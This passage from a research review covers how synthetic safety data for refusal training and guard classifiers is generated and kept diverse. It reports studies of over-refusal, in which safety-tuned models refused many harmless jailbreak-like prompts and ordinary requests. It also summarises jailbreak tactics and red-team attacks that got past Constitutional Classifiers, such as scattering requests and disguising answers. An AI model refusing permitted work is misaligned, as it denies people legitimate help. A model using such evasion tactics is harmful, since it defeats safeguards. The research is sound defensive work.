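| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless) | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness to a given text | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The best steered data beat prompting for three of the four behaviours, but this comparison favours steering because it sets the best of at least 28 steering configurations against a single prompting run. Only 41 of the 136 configurations beat prompting, none of them for toxicity. The original examples were better than any generated ones for all four behaviours, usually by a wide margin.

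Stronger steering made the unwanted behaviour more obvious, but it made the replies less coherent and usually more repetitive as a set. Deshpande and colleagues therefore looked for a score that predicts which generated data will train a good detector. They tried the harmonic mean of steering success and coherence, with and without a measure of diversity. A harmonic mean is low if any score in it is low, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of only 0.25, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63.

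Without diversity, this score's correlation with the detector's AUROC ranged from −0.05 to 0.38 across the four behaviours. Adding n-gram diversity made the correlations more consistent, at 0.27 to 0.43, but they were still weak. Each correlation comes from 28 training runs, so a value of 0.27 has a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.58. Coherence alone predicted the AUROC far better for three behaviours (0.60 to 0.88), but for sycophancy the relationship was reversed (−0.69). In a smaller experiment that steered only one layer of the model, the three-part score had higher correlations, from 0.62 to 0.65.

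Diversity helped predict which data was useful, but readability seems to have mattered more, much as quality did in *BARE*'s mathematics experiments. The four behaviours are also quite different from harmful requests, so the result may not apply to detectors for those requests.

### Difficult prompts or a random selection?

A developer who has more prompts than they need could keep the ones the model most often gets wrong. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, compared this with choosing prompts at random. They took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was harmful, and each prompt's difficulty score was the share of its replies judged harmful.

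The researchers discarded prompts that never drew a harmful reply, because the model had nothing to learn from them, and the few that always did, because there was no safe reply to train on. About 2,400 prompts remained for each of two Llama models. The researchers then trained each model on either the hardest half or a random half, always using one of the model's own safe replies as the target. In another version, they alternated the harmful prompts with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks, such as elaborate role-play with an innocent purpose.

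The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's test prompts, with one reply per prompt, followed by the share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.5%, 22.4% | 20.1%, 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1%, 83.8% | 1.1%, 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1%, 78.6% | 0.9%, 91.4% |
| Hardest half with harmless prompts | 5.1%, 49.0% | 3.4%, 66.2% |
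| Random half with harmless prompts | 7.9%, 30.0% | 6.8%, 52.4% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made both models refuse nearly anything that looked like a jailbreak. They also refused 32% to 55% of ordinary harmless requests, up from about 5%. With so much refusal, the choice of harmful prompts made little difference until the researchers added harmless prompts to the training data. Training on the hardest half of the harmful prompts then led to fewer successful attacks than training on a random half, but more over-refusal.

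Neither selection is clearly better, because a model that refuses more prompts of a certain style will also block more attacks in that style. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier prompts, teaches the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more finely. They did not measure how varied either half was, so their explanation is a guess. The true difference may be larger than the table shows, because a random half also contains about half of the hardest prompts.

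Choosing the hardest examples can reduce variety. Suppose the school's assistant fails on most plays but only a few translation exercises. The hardest half would then be mostly plays, and the assistant would be trained on few translation exercises. Choosing by difficulty fixes the most frequent failures first, but it may leave out rarer ones that an attacker could still use.

The harmless prompts had a larger effect than the choice between the two halves. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they lowered refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts from 84% to 49% with the hardest half, and from 79% to 30% with the random half, but attack success rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. The harmful prompts were the same with and without them, so this comparison isolates the effect of the harmless data better than most. Both models still refused more of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts than before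 the training.

### Several source models

Using several generators easily adds variety but doesn't always make a model safer. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied this with general question answering, not safety data. They took about 15,000 questions and instructions from Dolly, a human-written dataset, and had language models write new answers. A single Llama model wrote all the answers in one version, while in the other, four models of similar size, including that Llama model, each wrote some of them. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the answers.

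Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the experiment tested whether varied sources would limit the damage. It combined 40 harmful requests with 28 jailbreak templates, and a judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of replies rated 4 or 5, followed by a diversity score for the model's answers to ordinary questions, based on self-BLEU but reversed so that higher means more varied.

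| Model trained | Size of the source models | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Small | 66%, 53.7 | 59%, 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Small | 64%, 55.1 | 40%, 56.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Medium | 22%, 55.1 | 29%, 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Large | 30%, 57.2 | 51%, 61.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the rates were 38% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one, so all the datasets did some damage. When small models wrote the answers, using four sources did less damage than using one, but when medium or large models wrote them, four sources did more damage.

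Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about what is safe, which would make the trained model's refusals more brittle, but they did not test this. Another difference is that the single source was always a Llama model, and in two rows it was the model being trained. Training on its own answers might have changed the 70-billion-parameter model only a little, which would explain its low rate of 22%. But the 8-billion-parameter model also trained on its own answers, and its rate rose from 38% to 66%, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers caution that their experiment can't separate diversity from the other effects of mixing models with different styles and safety training.

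Using several sources helped preserve the variety of the model's output. At every source size, the larger model's answers differed more from one another with four sources than with one. Both models also repeated themselves less within each answer and predicted human-written text better. The smaller model's perplexity on that text (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step) was 6.9 with four sources and 11.0 with one. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, hardly changed.

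However, varied output did not go together with safety. With four large sources, the 70-billion-parameter model gave its most varied answers and had one of its highest rates of harmful replies. Training on the original human answers had a similar effect, with a diversity score of 61.5 and 48% harmful replies. When the researchers asked the harmful questions directly, without a jailbreak template, the smaller model gave seriously harmful replies to 47% of them after training on human answers, compared with 4% or less after training on generated answers.

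The human answers were more varied in wording than those of any of the 12 source models. They were also about a third as long on average, which raises the measured variety and may have affected the trained models in other ways. Some harmful replies from models trained on human answers were low quality, so they would have been less useful to an attacker.

The experiment used the same questions throughout and varied only the source of the answers, so it gives little evidence about whether more varied harmful requests improve refusals. It does show that a developer can't judge a model's safety by the variety of its output, or assume that adding generators will help.

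### Differences between training runs

Two models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses, which makes small differences between datasets hard to interpret. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) correlates models' vulnerability to each attack prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean two models are weak against the same prompts to the same relative degree. For pairs of models trained in the same way, the correlation was 0.85 on human-written jailbreaks and 0.77 on prompts from WildJailbreak.

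The researchers then kept the training run fixed and replaced the safety data used in supervised fine-tuning. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation between results before and after the change was about 0.90, so the new data barely changed which prompts worked. On WildJailbreak it was only about 0.31, possibly because one of the two safety datasets contained more attacks like WildJailbreak's. The study compared only two safety datasets, and the correlations don't measure how many prompts worked.

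This is a reason for caution about experiments that test mainly on WildJailbreak, as Gupta and colleagues did. A change in the training data may greatly affect how a model handles those prompts but have little effect on how it handles attacks that people write. Gupta and colleagues also trained each model only once per condition, and Schaffelder and Gatt appear to have done the same. Repeated runs would show whether a gap like the 3 percentage points between the hardest half and the random half is larger than the normal difference between runs on the same data.

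## How do developers keep generated safety data broad?

Developers add variety by using base models as generators, quality-diversity search, self-play and mixed source models. They also write longer lists of topics, rewrite the generated prompts, take attack tactics from real conversations, imitate the style of real users, and add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each method increases some kinds of variety but not others.

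### Generators that refuse

All of these methods need a model that will write harmful requests, and many models refuse. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, tried two open models described as "uncensored", but both still refused many tasks, so they switched to a third. Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, got poor results with Llama 3 and used Mistral's open model Mixtral instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used an internal Anthropic model trained to be helpful but not harmless, and still had to filter out occasional refusals.

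Refusals can also narrow the data in particular languages. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from Astroware AI, reports that models asked to translate harmful prompts typically refused 5% to 20% of them, depending on the language. An English-language filter missed one refusal written in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless prompt. A model used to check whether translations kept their harmful intent also rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations, although a manual review found them accurate. Astroware turned this check off for Amharic and some other African languages because it would have removed most of their harmful examples.

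### Lists of topics and written rules

SAGE-RT is an early pipeline that starts from a taxonomy instead of example requests.

1. A model divides the 32 subcategories of an existing safety taxonomy into 320 narrower ones.
2. An uncensored model writes blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts about each.
3. Another model turns every text into nine types of request, such as direct questions, role-play and coding tasks. It then rewrites them with different details, for instance replacing a doctor in a role-play with another character.

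The texts in the middle step bring in topics that nobody listed. An article about forged school letters might mention handwriting, the school's letterhead and what to say if a teacher phones home, and each of these can become a request. This process produced 51,000 prompt-response pairs on about 1,500 topics, but the attack tactics were still limited to the nine types.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prompts on existing models and counted a category as broken if at least one of its prompts drew an unsafe answer. Llama-3-8B failed in 91% of the 32 subcategories but 21% of the narrower categories. Most of the difference comes from the number of prompts per category. With 3,000 prompts in total, each subcategory got about 94 and each narrower category about 11. If every prompt had a 2.1% chance of drawing an unsafe answer, the expected failure rates would be 87% and 21%. The researchers left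 the effect of training on the data to future work, so these results don't show whether the extra topics improve refusals.

Like Constitutional AI, Anthropic's classifiers start from a constitution, here a set of rules about what is allowed and what isn't. For example, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemical weapons. A model writes requests and answers for each rule, and the researchers use them to train two guard models, one for requests and one for answers. A developer can cover a new threat by adding a rule and generating more data. But the constitution also limits what the data covers. Sharma and colleagues' main example covers only chemical weapons, and they did not train the classifiers in that example to catch anything else, such as plans for a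 bank robbery.

HaloGuard has a much longer list, with 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. Its developers argue that a broad instruction produces only a few typical cases, so the generator needs narrow instructions. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o seemed to run short of new things to write about a single topic. For each subcategory, the program also varies the form of the request, the level of detail and the format. The developers can see which combinations lack examples and generate more of them. They did not train a guard on a shorter list for comparison, so the benefit of 2,940 subcategories is unknown. A harm that nobody listed can enter the data only through a catch-all policy.

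### Rewriting the generated prompts

A topic list does not guarantee varied wording. Kumar and colleagues criticize an earlier taxonomy-based method for beginning many of its requests with the same phrase. To add variety, Sharma and colleagues put their generated prompts through transformations including translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), known jailbreak techniques, and combinations of these.

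Paraphrasing adds wordings, translation adds languages, and the jailbreak techniques add tactics, but none of them adds a topic. A program that can apply or skip each of ten transformations can make 1,024 versions of the school's seed, all of them requests for the same forged note.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the transformations help by varying how many they used while keeping the training data at a quarter of the full amount. Classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms. Because the amount of data stayed the same, the improvement probably came from the added variety.

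The researchers also tested the full system on 5,681 attacks that used techniques and transformations absent from the training data. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the system can stop unfamiliar tactics, but it doesn't show how much the varied data contributed. The classifier that screens answers did better on these attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that a request disguised in an unfamiliar way may still lead to a familiar kind of answer, so the test was less of a challenge for this classifier. All the attacks also concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, the only topic the constitution covers.

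The researchers avoided the need for wide coverage of one tactic, in which a user sets up a code with the model. They trained the request classifier to block any such attempt, whatever the code might hide. A developer then doesn't have to anticipate every code, but people who use codes for harmless purposes also get blocked.

People could still find wordings that the paraphrases had not covered. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for attacks on an early version that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. About 183 people took part, and none got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But rewording harmful questions to sound innocent was one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the resulting answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

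Some weaknesses had little to do with the variety of the data. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes attacks that scatter a request across a longer text, and others that disguise the answer so that it makes sense only next to the request. The second kind works because the classifier for answers never sees the request, and more examples of answers can't supply that information. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. For this they reused the classifier for requests, without training it on exchanges.

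Human testers then found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old design. The rate fell by about half, but if the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 25% of the time. A later version, which also uses the guarded model's internal activity, flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on it drew answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's.

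### Tactics from real conversations

A developer can collect the tactics people already use instead of inventing them. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations. They kept 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model and where OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged either the prompt or its original reply. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then used the 35 as seeds to search all the prompts for the same tactics and new ones. Merging similar descriptions left 5,688 clusters of tactics, such as hiding a harmful request in a joke.

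This method bootstraps from a small seed set, but the new tactics come from what thousands of people wrote rather than from what the model tends to generate. Jiang and colleagues found only 66 to 84 clusters in samples from three public safety datasets, but each sample had just 500 prompts, which exaggerates the gap between the datasets and the conversations. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison, at 6.3 for the conversations and about 2 for the safety datasets.

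Models then combined two to seven randomly chosen tactics to disguise each plain harmful request. Pairs alone allow about 16 million combinations. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples of four types: plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on general instructions mixed with different parts of WildJailbreak. The table gives attack success rates. Every safety set in it includes harmless examples.

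| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Older human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Plain prompts | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Disguised prompts | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on plain prompts made the model refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, but disguised ones still worked more than half the time. Covering many topics therefore did not make up for missing tactics. When trained only on disguised prompts, the model answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. The WildJailbreak test attacks come from the same process as the training data, so the last column is a better test of unfamiliar attacks.

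The amount of data mattered too. Adding 2,000 examples to 150,000 general instructions made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 examples to raise the average rate of appropriate responses above 95%. A larger sample also contains more tactics and topics, so this experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

WildJailbreak still has fixed limits. GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful requests from 13 risk categories, and the conversations contributed no topics. All the conversations had a single user message, so tactics that build up over a long chat are missing. The data also lacks tactics that the moderation filter flagged in neither the prompt nor the reply. Models wrote the disguised prompts, so the data has the tactics of real users but not necessarily their wording.

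### Imitating how real people write

HaloGuard's developers vary the wording of generated prompts by giving the generator a real prompt to imitate. The program looks up a prompt on a similar subject, and the generator copies its length, tone and vocabulary. Models tend to write more than they are asked for, so the program requests prompts shorter than the target length and keeps very short ones from being expanded. The generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one in the same style, so that bad spelling or a casual tone doesn't reveal which one is harmful.

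Translation can undo this work by turning slang into polished prose, so the program has the translating model describe the original's tone before translating.

The developers did not train a version without style matching, so its effect is hard to judge. Many of the real prompts came from the training portions of public benchmarks, and HaloGuard was evaluated on the test portions of some of the same benchmarks. Its largest leads over other guards were on two of these, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The leads may come partly from training on prompts in the same style, which would help less with users who write differently.

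### Controlling the distance from the seeds

GRAID controls how far new prompts are from the originals. Rad and colleagues began with 600 prompts in each category of harm and generated more in two stages.

In the first stage, a model tries to recreate an existing prompt from its category and a single vector $t$, the sum of the embeddings of its tokens. A sum does not record word order. "My mother wrote the school a note" and "The school wrote my mother a note" have the same one, so the model usually produces a variation instead of a copy. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

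$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_i w_i \lVert t - e_i \rVert, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert t - e_i \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert t - e_j \rVert}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong token, $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th output token, and $\alpha$ is 3. The weights $w_i$ are largest for the tokens closest to $t$, so the penalty mainly pulls those tokens towards $t$. This stage keeps the new prompts close to the old ones.

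In the second stage, a model rewrites each prompt, and the program accepts the rewrite only if its embedding is sufficiently different from the original's. A judge model also checks that the rewrite still belongs to the same category and follows the instructions. If a rewrite fails, the generator gets an explanation and tries again.

The researchers trained two small classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, on the results. The table gives their F1 scores on two test sets, with the number of training prompts per category in brackets.

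| Test set and classifier | Original prompts (600) | With variations (1,200) | With checked rewrites (2,400) | With unchecked rewrites (2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The scores rise with each stage, but so does the amount of data. The last two columns use equal amounts of data, and the checks add between 0.01 and 0.05 to the scores there. That gain could come from greater distance or from removing mislabelled prompts, because the checks cover both.

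GRAID mostly adds variety in wording. Every new prompt has to keep the category of its original, so harms outside the seed categories can't appear. Distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee a new tactic either, since Lee, Kim and colleagues found that rewording alone can move two texts' embeddings far apart. Rad and colleagues also give no error rate for harmless prompts.

### Harmless prompts and the keyword shortcut

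A dataset can have a wide range of harmful prompts and still teach a classifier to react to keywords. Suppose 900 of the school's forgery requests contain the phrase "note from my mother", and the harmless side consists of general conversation in which the phrase appears once. Among training prompts with that phrase, the harmful share is

$$\frac{900}{900+1} \approx 99.9\%$$

A classifier can get nearly all of these right by looking for the phrase alone. It will then block a pupil who asks what to do about a lost note from his mother, and it may miss a forgery request that doesn't contain the phrase. If the developer adds 900 harmless prompts with the same phrase, the share falls to about 50%, and the classifier has to learn some other difference.

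The same shortcut can form around tactics. Jiang and colleagues trained models with and without the harmless parts of WildJailbreak.

| Safety data | Older human-written jailbreaks that worked | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All harmful | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All harmful and harmless | 14.0% | 1.6% |

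Models trained on disguised harmful requests without harmless examples refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A model trained only on plain harmful requests refused 2.0% of them, so the disguises in the training data caused the over-refusal.

Adding harmless examples also made the older jailbreaks much less successful. On WildJailbreak's own attacks, however, the model trained only on disguised harmful prompts did slightly better than the one that also had harmless examples (1.0% of attacks succeeded, against 2.5%). This suggests that that model had learned to recognise the style of the generated attacks, which didn't help with jailbreaks written in another style. Refusals of a third set of simple jailbreaks hardly changed. The training sets with harmless examples were also larger.

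Sharma and colleagues found a similar effect with guard models. They removed the prompts generated from the harmless part of their constitution but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Classifiers trained with the generated harmless prompts were over 40% more robust to attacks than those trained without them. Harmless data can help a guard detect attacks because developers set its threshold to limit false alarms. If a guard gives many harmless prompts high scores, developers have to set a high threshold, and more attacks fall below it.

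The harmless rules covered everyday chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, and ordinary topics such as gardening. Leaving out any one of these three groups made the classifiers worse. Even with all three, the finished classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

HaloGuard pairs every harmful subcategory with a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and vocabulary but has a different purpose. For arson, the counterpart might be a fire investigator's question about accelerants. The developers apply disguises such as role-play to both sides, and they add a separate set of everyday prompts to keep the guard from flagging ordinary requests. Harmful prompts make up 35% of the data, harmless prompts close to a harmful topic 48%, and everyday prompts 17%.

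Across seven benchmarks, the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its developers reviewed many of the errors and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. Correcting these labels lowers the miss rate to 3.1%. However, the developers judged the labels by HaloGuard's own rules, so some of these cases may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

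The HaloGuard report doesn't include a test without the pairs, so it's unclear how much they contribute. The pairs could also teach a guard a new shortcut, which is to treat a scholarly tone as a sign that a prompt is safe. The harmless counterparts use nine kinds of legitimate purpose, including legal, historical and scientific ones. Some of the harmful prompts use research as a pretext, which should make this shortcut less likely.

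A guard model can also learn to use a prompt's language as a shortcut for judging harm. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated both harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages.

The problem became smaller but did not go away. The table gives the smaller model's error rates in a multilingual test.

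| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

Even in English, the rate of false alarms was about five times the 4.3% average on the other benchmarks, so such rates depend heavily on the test. HaloGuard's developers blame the results for Indic and Southeast Asian languages on a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of the training data for the Indic group and 30.1% for the Southeast Asian group. But the shares are even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European group (26.7%), where the guard did far better. Poor translations or the underlying model's weaker grasp of Indic and Southeast Asian languages might explain the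 gap instead. A larger HaloGuard model, with 4 billion parameters, still flagged 60.7% of safe prompts in Indic languages.

The developers translated the plain prompts and their harmless counterparts but left most of the disguised versions untranslated, so the data has far fewer role-play attacks in Tamil than in English. No training prompt mixes two languages, although many people do when they write to a chatbot.
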